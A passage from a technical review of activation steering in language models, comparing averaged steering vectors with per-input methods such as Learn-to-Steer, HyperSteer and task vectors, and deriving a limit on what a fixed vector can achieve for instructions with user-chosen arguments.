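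Agreement can change without a matching change in steering. Braun and, separately, Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlations. A clear internal representation of the behaviour could produce both high agreement and good steering without one causing the other.

### Two meanings of low agreement

Low agreement can occur when each example has a good vector of its own, which averaging destroys. It can also occur when no example has a usable direction, in which case averaging removes nothing useful.

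The calculation is the same whether the part that varies between examples is useful or not. In the worked example, with 450 examples and 450 different sentences, replacing each sentence's part with pure noise of the same length leaves the averaged vector's length at 2.00 and its cosine with a single difference at 0.56.

Braun and colleagues also raise the possibility that a behaviour has a consistent direction but the training examples fail to reveal it. Braun argues against this in the thesis, because vectors from different kinds of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, even though they could point in quite different directions, with cosines as low as 0.07. Braun concludes that success depends on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably won't solve the problem.

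That conclusion doesn't apply to the End Checker. Braun changed the text around the questions but kept the target behaviour the same, whereas holding the closing sentence constant would change the behaviour the vector is meant to produce.

One of Braun's checks gives little support to the first situation, in which a good direction exists and the average misses it. Linear discriminant analysis found a direction that separated the two classes completely, even in the less steerable datasets, where the classes overlapped along the line between their means. But each dataset supplied only 1,000 activations, and each activation of this model has 4,096 numbers. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

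Bhattarai and Alhanai's synthetic experiment also leaves the question open, because it didn't include a case in which each example has its own direction. They built each artificial dataset of activations around one known direction, added other features as noise, and measured how well the averaged vector recovered that direction. Directional agreement tracked the recovery closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 6,000 runs. This is good evidence that directional agreement indicates how well an average has recovered a common direction.

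Grouping the examples by argument would show whether the part that varies is content or noise. In the noise-free example with ten sentences, two differences have a cosine of 1 if they share a sentence and 4/13, or about 0.31, if they don't. If the part that varies were noise, the cosine would be about 0.31 in both cases. Adding noise of length 3 to the sentences' own parts lowers the cosines to 0.59 and 0.18, but the gap is still easy to detect. Finding out whether a single sentence's vector works would still require steering with it.

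### What averaging gets right

Averaging also improves vectors when the examples differ only by noise. Akar's bachelor's thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), shows this for steering towards German. Akar tested whether text added to a prompt could reproduce the effect of a steering vector. For each of 30 prompts, a search algorithm looked for a string of tokens that would move Gemma 2 2B's activations close to where a German steering vector would put them. Akar then subtracted the activations without the string from those with it and steered with the difference.

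At double strength, steering each prompt with the vector from its own string produced German on 63.3% of prompts, and steering with the mean of all 30 vectors produced it on 80.0%. At normal strength, the figures were 50.0% and 66.7%.

The required language is the same for every prompt, so averaging removes no content. But the strings came from 30 separate searches, and each probably had its own side effects. In the decomposition, aₖ is the same in every example and only eᵢ varies, so the average should do better, and it did.

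The evidence is weak, though. The gap is five prompts out of 30 at each strength. Even if the mean vector had succeeded on every prompt where the individual vectors did, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Akar also tested the mean vector on the same 30 prompts used to compute it.

Bas and Novak found something similar. As they added examples, the raw difference between the positive and negative activations shrank, but steering improved, and the best results came at a higher steering strength. This would be expected if part of the difference in a small sample is noise, which makes the vector longer without making it more useful.

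The objection to averaging should therefore apply only to averaging over arguments, since averaging over base queries helps by reducing noise. Suppose there are 45 examples of each of ten sentences, and each example has a component of length 3 along its sentence and noise of length 3. Averaging all 450 examples together leaves noise of about 0.14 and a component of 0.3 along each sentence. Averaging each sentence's examples separately leaves noise of about 0.45 but keeps the full component of 3. For instructions with arguments, separate averages are much better, and they are a step towards a vector for each input.

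Keeping the target the same doesn't always preserve the content. Bas and Novak computed a separate vector for each public figure, so the examples for Marie Curie were all about her. Steering towards public figures still scored only 51.4 out of 100, while telling the same model whom to imitate scored 89.1. Mixing different people in one average can't explain this gap. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Bas and Novak suggest that steering has trouble supplying specific knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. They also found that steered answers across all the behaviours were much less relevant to the question than prompted ones, so steering too strongly may explain some of the gap.

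### A selection rule with the same effect

A method can discard the content that differs without taking a plain average. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build the steering vectors in *SAIF* with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of France.

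He and colleagues start from 800 pairs of prompts, with and without an instruction. For each feature j, they count how often the instruction switches it on, meaning that the feature is active with the instruction and inactive without it:

Cⱼ = (number of pairs in which the instruction switches on feature j) / 800

They steer with the 15 highest-scoring features, each at its mean strength in the examples where it was active.

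Averaging works well for content that stays the same. In the vector for translating into French, the second-ranked feature favours the tokens "French", "France" and "Paris". French is the argument of the instruction "translate into this language", and it survives because it is the same in every example. In the example of including a keyword, the keyword is "Sunday". Given a Russian sentence about yachting, one steered model gave a response that wasn't sensible but did include the keyword: "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information."

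If the examples contained ten equally common closing sentences, a feature that responds to only one of them would score at most 0.1, while features for endings or for instructions in general could score close to 1. Only the 15 highest-scoring of some 65,000 features are selected, so the sentence's feature would almost certainly be left out. With 450 such sentences, it would score at most about 0.002.

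A plain average keeps every sentence's contribution at a fraction of its size, whereas the rule used by He and colleagues leaves out entirely any feature it doesn't select. A selected feature would be restored to its full typical strength, because they compute the strength only from examples where the feature is active.

He et al. use the same principle to filter out the effects of wording. They noticed that a vector built from a single wording of an instruction tends to capture that wording and barely works for a paraphrase. So they wrote each instruction in six ways, including versions in Chinese, German and Japanese, and looked for features that respond to all of them. Features tied to one wording score low and drop out. A closing sentence that changes from example to example would drop out in the same way.

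Keeping more features is unlikely to solve the problem. On translation into French, the smaller Gemma followed the instruction best with 15 features and did steadily worse as the number rose towards 30, apparently because the extra features added noise. A longer list might eventually include the features for any given closing sentence, but it would also include those for all the others.

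## Replacing the average with a vector for each input

If averaging removes the content that differs between examples, a vector made for each input should keep it. Anyone who has the full instruction for a new input can compute this vector as the per-example difference, but they could also just put the instruction in the prompt. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to produce the vector from other information. Whether their methods could supply a closing sentence depends on the information they use.

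### How Learn-to-Steer works

*Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison between per-input vectors and their average. The experiments steered LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers written questions about images.

For each input they prepare two completions, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. Suppose the image shows a skier and the question asks whether there is a couch in it. The desired completion starts with "No" and describes the skier, while the other starts with "Yes" and places a couch in the snow. The researchers append each completion to the query, run the model on both texts, and record the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at a middle layer. For questions like this one they average the activations over the completion's tokens, and for safety queries they use only the last token. The difference is that input's own steering vector:

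z = h⁺ − h⁻

They then run the model on the original query and add αz to its activations, where α is the steering strength. They call this prompt-to-steer, or P2S. It requires knowing the right completion in advance, so they treat it as an oracle that measures what steering could achieve with perfect knowledge of what each input requires.

Their practical method, learn-to-steer or L2S, predicts the vector instead. A small network g, with two layers and 100 units between them, takes the activation h at the last token of the query, before the model has written anything. The researchers train g mainly to minimize the squared error

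‖z − g(h)‖²

over the training queries. For a new query they compute g(h) once and add αg(h) to the activation of every token the model writes. Training takes about a minute or less on one graphics card.

The baseline adds the mean of the same training vectors to every input. Both methods therefore use the same examples, but only L2S can adapt its direction to the query. A second baseline adds a random vector of similar length to show how much any disturbance of this size changes the output.

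### Yes-or-no questions about images

POPE is a benchmark for a common fault of such models, which is to report objects that aren't in the image. It has three subsets of 3,000 questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions in each. The subsets differ in how the benchmark picks the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Parekh and colleagues kept a fifth of the data for testing and found these accuracies:

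| Subset | No steering | Random direction | Mean vector | L2S | P2S (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.877 | 0.899 |
| Popular | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| Adversarial | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.834 |

The mean vector did slightly worse than no steering on all three POPE subsets. It answered roughly 4, 11 and 5 fewer questions correctly out of about 600 test questions in each, which could be chance. L2S answered about 21 or 22 more correctly than no steering on each of the first two subsets and about 13 more on the third. The paper reports no significance tests for POPE, but a gain of this size on all three subsets is unlikely to be luck.

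Parekh and colleagues attribute the mean's failure to the variety of objects in the completions. The balance of answers offers a simpler reason. Let a be the part of a vector that favours "Yes" over "No". Questions whose answer is yes contribute +a, and questions whose answer is no contribute −a. With half of each, the mean keeps

½a + ½(−a) = 0

When a vector is averaged over ten closing sentences, each sentence still contributes a tenth. Here the average retains nothing specific to the answer, only what correct completions share regardless of the answer, and that evidently didn't help.

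The vectors in the P2S column come from the correct answers. For a question whose answer is no, the researchers subtract the activations for a "Yes" completion from those for a "No" completion, so the vector already contains the answer. The P2S results therefore show that a vector can give the model a yes-or-no answer, not that steering helps LLaVA to see what is in the picture. Even this was unreliable, since the steered model still got 10% to 17% of the questions wrong. At steering strengths above 1, responses drifted away from the usual form, and fewer of them had the correct answer in their first few words.

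L2S isn't given the answer to a test question, so it has to predict the answer from the activation. In effect, g is partly learning to classify questions as yes or no, using thousands of questions with known answers. The paper doesn't compare L2S with a plain classifier trained on the same activations, which would be the fair comparison. The advantage of L2S over the unsteered model might come mostly from this extra training, though the result would still show that a predicted vector can deliver what the mean can't.

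L2S achieved 62% of the oracle's gain on the random subset, 44% on the popular one and 34% on the adversarial one. One would expect this order if L2S is limited by how clearly the activation indicates the answer, since a model is more likely to be wrong about an object that usually appears in similar scenes.

The effect was small on longer answers. When LLaVA described 500 images in detail, L2S lowered the two standard measures of invented objects from 17.3 to 16.1 and from 52.8 to 51.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a judge, chose the steered description in 64% of cases. The researchers didn't test the mean vector on this task, so these results can't be compared with averaging.

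### Refusing, or referring to an expert

The second test is closer to an instruction with an argument, because the right behaviour changes from query to query. In MMSafetyBench, the written question is harmless and asks for the steps of an activity named by a caption in the image. Parekh and colleagues used a version with 1,531 queries in 12 scenarios. In nine scenarios, the activity is illegal or harmful, such as hacking into a bank account, and the model should decline to help. The other three concern legal, financial and health advice, and the model should refer the user to a human expert.

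The researchers wrote one pair of completions for harmful activities, one for legal or financial advice, and one for health advice. They used these pairs to make two averaged vectors to compare with L2S. The mixed mean averages the vectors produced by applying each pair to the queries it suits. The refusal mean uses the pair for harmful activities on every query, including requests for advice.

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, scored harm by estimating the probability that each response was unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of responses whose probability is above a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. The referral score is the share of responses in the three advice scenarios that contain a phrase such as "consult with". Gemini 2.0 Flash rated quality from 0 to 9.

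| Method | Unsafe score (lower is better) | Referral score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Mixed mean | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Refusal mean | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| P2S (oracle) | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

The mixed mean improved referral compared with the refusal mean but weakened harm avoidance, where it did little better than a random direction. The refusal mean avoided harm well, but it often made the model treat innocent requests for advice as dangerous. L2S had the best score on both referral and harm avoidance.

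L2S and the mixed mean differ in how unsafe their responses were, and the difference is significant at the 1% level. L2S and the refusal mean do not clearly differ on this measure (p = 0.75), so the case for L2S over the refusal mean depends on referral. The paper gives no significance test for referral, but all six scores are consistent with a test set of 76 advice queries. With that many queries, L2S would have referred the user in 30 cases, the mixed mean in 25 and the refusal mean in 21. Even if L2S referred the user in every case where the mixed mean did, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the five extra cases. The advantage over the refusal mean could be significant, with a p-value as low as 0.004.

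L2S did as well as the oracle it imitates, and the small differences in its favour are probably chance. But its predicted vectors could work better than the originals, because a small network can't reproduce every peculiarity of thousands of vectors. It smooths them out, which removes noise just as averaging does.

### How different the vectors were

In an appendix, Parekh and colleagues compared the safety vectors by cosine similarity. Similarity was very high between vectors from the same pair of completions and very low between vectors from different pairs. The average cosine similarity between a single vector and the mixed mean was 0.73.

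A cosine of 0.73 may seem high for an average that works badly, but a simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose three quarters of the queries call for refusal and an eighth for each kind of advice, which is about right if 76 of some 306 test queries concern advice. Suppose also that all vectors have the same length, that those of one kind are identical, and that the three kinds are at right angles. The average cosine with the mean is then

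√(0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²) ≈ 0.77

Most of this agreement comes from the majority. A refusal vector has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the mean, while an advice vector has only 0.16. An average over groups of different sizes can therefore look representative while containing little of the content required for inputs in the smaller groups.

The calculation doesn't explain why the mixed mean's unsafe score was nearly twice the refusal mean's. If the mixed mean points almost the same way as the refusal vectors, it should avoid harm almost as well. The steering strengths may be part of the reason, because the researchers chose the strength separately for each method, taking the highest that kept quality within 10% of the unsteered model's. The advice vectors may also do more to undo a refusal than their small share of the mean suggests.

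The test also requires less variation between vectors than the name "per-input" implies. It uses only three pairs of completions, and vectors from the same pair are nearly alike, so a classifier that picked one of three averaged vectors might do about as well as L2S. This would mean averaging separately for each argument, which is practical when there are only three. To check whether the query itself affects the vector, the researchers also computed vectors using the refusal pair for all queries and plotted them with t-SNE. The points still grouped loosely by scenario.

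### What the query can reveal

L2S succeeds on these tasks because the query determines what the model should do. The photo shows whether there is a couch, and the caption about a bank account shows that the model should decline. These instructions are type (b), since the output varies but a competent writer could infer it from the query, whereas a closing sentence that a user has chosen is type (c).

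Two users can both ask for facts about Lionel Messi and want different closing sentences. If the prompt contains only the base query, the activation h is identical in both cases, so L2S has to add the same vector for both users. Training on more examples wouldn't help. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of z among inputs with the same h. If z contains the sentence-specific part aₖ from the earlier decomposition, and the K sentences are equally common whatever the query, then

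E[aₖ | h] = E[aₖ] = (1/K) Σ aₖ

L2S would learn to predict the average it was meant to replace. It could still adapt other parts of the vector to the query, and its prediction might be slightly better where the ending suits the topic, but it couldn't recover "Naomi thanks you for reading."

The oracle doesn't have this problem, and an End Checker version of P2S would be easy to run. It would take the difference vector for one query and one sentence, and add it to the activations for the same query without the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues already computed these differences but steered only with their average. If each vector made the model produce the corresponding sentence, the vectors must have contained the content before averaging removed it. Otherwise, averaging couldn't be the whole explanation.

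### HyperSteer: giving the network a description

A network can produce the right vector for a user's choice only if it receives some information about that choice. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces parameters for another network. The hypernetwork takes a written description of the target, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a base query, such as a request to explain how to sort numbers. It outputs one vector, which *HyperSteer* adds to the residual stream at layer 20 for every token.

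The hypernetwork is a copy of the steered model with some later layers removed and an extra component that lets it use the steered model's activations for the query. Sun and colleagues train it on example responses that show the target, adjusting it until the steered model, whose own weights stay fixed, gives those responses a high probability. Unlike L2S, which learns to copy existing vectors, HyperSteer can find any vector that produces the right text.

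With HyperSteer, a user would specify a closing sentence by writing it in the description. The argument about averages no longer applies, because two users who want different sentences now give the network different inputs. The network might still fail to encode the exact sentence in a vector, and the model might fail to reproduce the sentence from that vector.

The scores for HyperSteer come from a benchmark for steering methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 short descriptions of concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. One of their examples is the Golden Gate Bridge. A method has to bring the concept into responses to ordinary requests that usually have nothing to do with it. A language model then gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the request (I), and how fluent it is (F). The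 score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and runs from 0 to 2. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a response that talks about the bridge but ignores the question scores 0. A fluent response that clearly includes the concept but only partly relates to the request scores 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5.

Wu and colleagues found that asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method they tried. Sun and colleagues compared HyperSteer with those results on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 targets it had seen in training and 500 new ones.

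| Method | 2B, trained targets | 2B, new targets | 9B, trained targets | 9B, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Averaged vector | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and text of the query | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations for the query | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

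The full version slightly outscored prompting on targets from its training but scored below prompting on new ones. New targets are the relevant case for closing sentences, because users can always write one that wasn't in the training set. Scores on new targets rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training targets grew by the same factor, up to the full set of about 16,000.

The description-only version produces one vector per target and uses it for every query. Making the vector also depend on the query raised the score on new targets from 0.373 to 0.608 on the smaller model and from 0.633 to 0.934 on the larger. This suggests that a per-input vector can help even when the target stays the same, although the full version is also more complex, which may explain some of the gain.

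But varying content explains little of the averaged vector's low score. AxBench computes a separate average for each concept, so every example in an average shares the same concept. The description-only version also uses the same vector for every query, yet on trained targets for the smaller model it scores 0.512, against 0.178 for the average. More than half of the full version's lead over the averaged vector therefore does not require adapting to the input. That part of the lead probably comes from training the vector on the text it should produce.

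AxBench also can't show whether a vector encodes exact wording, which the End Checker requires, because a response gets full marks for a concept if it clearly includes that concept, regardless of wording.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of the written description. In its method, FLAS, a small network moves each token's activation in three steps and takes the description as input at every step. On new targets, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller Gemma and 1.113 on the larger, ahead of prompting on both. Without the description, the smaller model's score fell to 0.109, so nearly all the information about the target came from the description. FLAS can use the text again for each token and doesn't have to fit it into one vector, so its success is weak evidence of what a single vector could do.

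These scores also leave out much of the damage steering can do. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, on 11 measures of side effects such as lost knowledge and weaker safety. Every activation steering method that expressed the target more strongly than prompting also did more harm on average. On English requests to the smaller Gemma, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance to the request by 0.11. HyperSteer raised the concept score by 0.79 and lowered relevance by 0.34, while FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06 and lowered relevance by 0.67.

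*VISTA* (2026) uses a hypernetwork inspired by HyperSteer, but its input is a summary of a user's values, inferred from a few survey answers, rather than a written description of the target. For multiple-choice questions, the network outputs a steering vector. For free text, it outputs 16 artificial tokens that go before the prompt and have considerably more capacity than one vector.

### IDEEA: choosing among several directions

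In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) steer the outputs of selected attention heads by choosing among a few directions computed in advance, without training a network. For each head, they collect activations from examples that show the target behaviour, such as truthful answers, and from examples that don't. They sort each set into the same number of clusters, between two and six. They then pair each cluster without the behaviour with one that has it, and take the direction from the first cluster's centre to the second's.

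As the model runs, its current activation determines which direction is added. The min-perp version uses the direction most closely aligned with that activation. The nearest-cluster version finds the closest cluster centre and uses the direction that belongs to it.

The main test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can be truthful by answering "I have no comment", so the score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. On six models, min-perp raised this score by 34% on average over the unsteered model, compared with 16% for a single mean direction added to attention heads in the same way. Min-perp beat the mean direction on four of the models, and nearest-cluster beat it on the other two. Part of the gain came from fewer refusals. On Llama 2 7B, the model refused 31% of the time with the mean direction and 8% with min-perp.

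The averages depend heavily on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled a low starting score. Without that model, the average gain is 20% for min-perp, 6% for the mean direction, and 21% for a third method, SEA, which applies the same projections to the activations for every input. So choosing a direction for each input seems to work better than using one mean direction, but a different fixed operation can do as well.

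All of IDEEA's directions lead towards the same target. If the examples required different closing sentences, the clusters might correspond to those sentences, but the activation for a base query would not indicate which sentence the user wants. The method would select an ending based on that activation, so the ending would be correct only by chance.

Wang and colleagues' pairing rule chooses the pairs whose directions agree most with one another. This works well for truthfulness, and dropping the rule lowered the score on all six models. For closing sentences, the rule would make the problem worse by favouring directions that share a general tendency to end politely over directions that differ by sentence. Two to six directions would also be too few for even the ten sentences in the worked example.

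### Whether anyone has tried closing sentences

Nobody appears to have tested L2S, HyperSteer, FLAS or IDEEA on the End Checker or any other instruction that requires an exact string chosen by the user. Yang and colleagues run HyperSteer and FLAS on IFEval, but they leave the instructions in the prompt and steer towards unrelated concepts to see how much steering interferes with instruction-following.

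Other work on steering towards IFEval's instructions tends to exclude the difficult types. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) selects JSON, upper and lower case, language, word inclusion and length as the types relevant to steering, and omits the End Checker.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) acknowledges the problem most directly. It uses the format prompts that Stolfo and colleagues built, and its method keeps one direction per instruction type while varying the strength from token to token. The paper points out that five of the types require arguments, such as the closing sentence for the End Checker, and that a setup with a single target doesn't model these. The version of the method that steers at every layer beat prompting on one of four models when all types were included, and on three when those five were excluded. The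 paper reports averages over types, so it is unknown how much the End Checker contributed to this change.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) keeps the instruction in the prompt and strengthens the model's attention to the instruction's tokens instead of adding a vector. The method weakens this effect whenever it would force an implausible next word. On IFEval, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. Such a method doesn't have to encode required content, such as a specific closing sentence, because the model can still attend to it in the prompt.

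## The view that any fixed vector has a ceiling

A network that receives only the base query can't predict which closing sentence a user has chosen, and a fixed vector doesn't even vary with the query. On this view, no fixed vector could have succeeded on the End Checker, even one that researchers had trained or found by luck instead of averaging.

### One correct ending in K

Suppose the test prompts require K different sentences equally often, the written instruction is absent, and the query gives no hint of which sentence the user wants. Let pₖ(q) be the probability that the steered model ends its response to query q with sentence k. This probability depends on the model, the query and the vector, and all three are the same whichever sentence the user has in mind. The chance of a correct ending is therefore

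(1/K) p₁(q) + (1/K) p₂(q) + … + (1/K) p_K(q) ≤ 1/K

because a response has only one ending, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The bound holds for each query, and so also for the average over queries.

With ten sentences, a fixed vector's accuracy can't exceed 10%. A vector can reach that ceiling by making the model end every response with "Hope you agree with me." or pick one of the ten at random. A vector that makes the model close politely in its own words scores 0%.

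The ceiling depends on the assumptions. If one required sentence is more common than the others, the ceiling is that sentence's share of the prompts. If the query hints at the required sentence, the ceiling rises to the accuracy of the best guess from the query. The ceiling also assumes that no required sentence ends with another and that scoring is strict. Loose scoring accepts a response if it passes with its last line removed, so a response could pass for either of two required sentences by putting one on each of its last two lines. That would double the ceiling to 20%.

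The argument isn't specific to steering and would hold equally for a model retrained from scratch. Missing information limits accuracy, and a fixed vector is one of many things that can't supply that information. Varying the steering strength by query doesn't help either, because the strength then depends only on the query.

Averaging can therefore explain little of the failure. With ten possible sentences, averaging can lower the pass rate by at most ten percentage points, because even the best fixed vector would fail on 90% of prompts. With 450 sentences, it can lower the rate by at most about 0.2 points. If the eight validation examples for the End Checker all required different sentences, the best fixed vector would have passed one of them, or two under the loose score.

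The bound rules out any fixed vector, even one that kept the content lost in averaging. The algebra of averaging still correctly describes what the averaged vector contains, but on its own it suggests that a better fixed vector would have worked. Under either explanation, a separate vector for each sentence might work.

### Fixed vectors that give different answers

The bound allows a fixed vector to produce different outputs for different inputs, and task vectors are the clearest example. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models a few worked examples of a task, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated word and an arrow. They recorded a middle layer's activation at the last arrow. Then they ran the models on a new word and an arrow, without any examples, and replaced the activation at that arrow with the recorded one.

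Strictly, this method replaces an activation instead of adding to it, but the inserted activation contains nothing about the new word. Hendel and colleagues tested the method on 18 tasks and seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with worked examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the right past tense for 1% of verbs unaided, 100% with the task vector and 98% with the examples. For capital cities, the figures were 17%, 84% and 86%.

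Todd and colleagues' function vector for capitals leads GPT-J to different answers for different countries. Their list has 197 countries, so a vector that always produced the same city would be right for about 0.5% of them. With their vector, GPT-J reached 83.2% accuracy. For South Africa, the vector increased the probability of the first part of "Pretoria" most, by a factor of about 110. For Syria, it increased the probability of "Damascus" most. Converting the vector directly into token scores gives other cities, led by Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and for South Africa the vector made those at most about three times as likely. The vector makes capitals more likely in general, but the particular city depends on the country in the prompt.

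A simple argument shows that the vector doesn't just shift each word's representation by a fixed amount. Suppose adding some offset a to the representation of "big" gave that of "small". The antonym of "small" is "big", so adding a again would have to lead back to where it started:

big + a + a = big

This requires a = 0, in which case "big" and "small" would have the same representation. Yet one function vector can make a model produce antonyms in both directions. A vector for "next item" made GPT-J output Monday for Sunday, January for December and a for z. This supports Todd and colleagues' view that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers.

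So fixed vectors have no general ceiling. The 1/K bound applies only when the same query can require any of K answers. A query like "the capital of Syria" has one answer, which the model can compute from the query.

### One synthetic worked example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that a task vector acts like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. If so, the vector should fail on tasks that one example can't specify, even when the query fully determines the answer.

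They start with a simplified transformer whose attention lacks the usual nonlinear step. Each training prompt contains pairs of number lists x and y with y = Wx, where W is a matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer W from the pairs and apply it to a new x. Earlier work had shown that a layer of attention can do this by using, up to a constant, the estimate

W′x = y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)

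This is a blend of the examples' outputs, weighted by how closely each example's input matches the new one.

Dong and colleagues then place an arrow token between each x and its y, as in the prompts used to extract task vectors. They show that training can settle on a solution in which the activation at the arrow holds a weighted sum of the worked examples: x* = Σ βᵢxᵢ and y* = Σ βᵢyᵢ. When someone inserts this activation into a prompt that has no examples, x* and y* become the only pair available, and the estimate shrinks to

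W′x = y*(x*·x)

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A matrix estimated from ten worked examples can have rank up to ten. A matrix estimated from a single example has rank one, so every output is the same list y* multiplied by a number that depends on the input.

Now consider a task that mixes both directions of a pairing, such as changing the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". Dong and colleagues call these bijection tasks. For each pair, W has to turn x into y and y into x. If W has rank one, x and y are both outputs and lie on the same line, so y = tx for some number t. Then

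x = Wy = tWx = ty = t²x

so t is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can swap two lists only if they are identical or exact opposites.

Dong and colleagues compared ten-example prompts with task vectors on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama to see whether the limit appears in a real model. "Mixed" means a query can come from either side of the pairing.

| Pairing | One way, prompt | One way, task vector | Mixed, prompt | Mixed, task vector |
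|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present tense to past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

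Changing case gives the clearest comparison, because the prompt succeeded on every query and the task vector on just over half. The steered model usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The vector scored 0.99 when the task was only to change uppercase to lowercase, so each direction works well separately.

The other rows are harder to interpret. On English to French and present to past, even the full prompt fell to just over half in the mixed version, so much of the vector's failure there may come from the difficulty of learning the mixed task from ten examples. Dong and colleagues explain the two exceptions with the algebra above. In copying, x and y are identical, and they treat antonyms as the case where x and y are opposites.

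Taken literally, the rank limit rules out much more than bijections. A rank-one matrix puts all its outputs on one line, so it couldn't send "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" if the two capital letters have unrelated representations. It couldn't send France to Paris and Syria to Damascus either. Yet the task vector scored 0.91 on one-way uppercase in the same table. Real models evidently do something after the vector is inserted that the simplified transformer doesn't, as Todd and colleagues also infer from the antonyms. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified model may not capture the complexity of real ones.

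The theory therefore correctly predicts where task vectors struggle, but it may not give the right reason. The model may instead already have one procedure for "uppercase" and another for "lowercase", and a vector extracted from mixed examples may trigger both at once. A different fixed vector might trigger a procedure for "change the case", if the model has one. The 1/K bound doesn't rule this out, because the letter itself shows its case and so no information is missing.

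### Trained vectors

An extracted vector's failure is weak evidence about what other fixed vectors could do. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained their vectors instead of extracting them. They added a vector to the activation at the last token of the query and adjusted that vector to make the correct answers more likely, without changing the model's weights.

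The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on seven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and judging whether a film review is positive. At the middle layer, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy. The extracted vectors averaged far less, with 37.8% for task vectors made using Hendel and colleagues' method and 37.3% for function vectors. Full prompts with eight examples averaged just under 80%. All three kinds of vector stay the same for every query within a task, so more than half of the gap between the extracted vectors and a perfect score came from how researchers had obtained them.

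However, the trained vectors were useful only for their own task. Yang and colleagues took a vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to six other tasks. It reached 46.2% on a very similar task with the same two answers, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the other five. They infer that a trained vector's direction depends strongly on the answer words its task requires. If this also holds for longer outputs, a vector trained to produce one closing sentence should be no use for producing another.

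*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) compares extracted vectors, trained fixed vectors and an input-conditioned network on GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL. These models have 0.8 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Eight of the tasks were inflections, such as turning a present-tense verb into its past tense or the reverse, and one was antonyms. Every answer was a single token.

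The network takes the activation for the new word and a summary of ten worked examples, made up of their average activation and the main directions in which they vary. From these it computes a vector to add at the middle layer. Because the new word's activation is an input, the vector can differ from word to word within a task, unlike a trained fixed vector.

Extracted vectors scored at most 0.10 on every task. The other methods gave these accuracies on GPT-2-large:

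| Task | Trained fixed vector | Input-conditioned network | Ten-example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Present to past | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Singular to plural | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| "-ing" form to present | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
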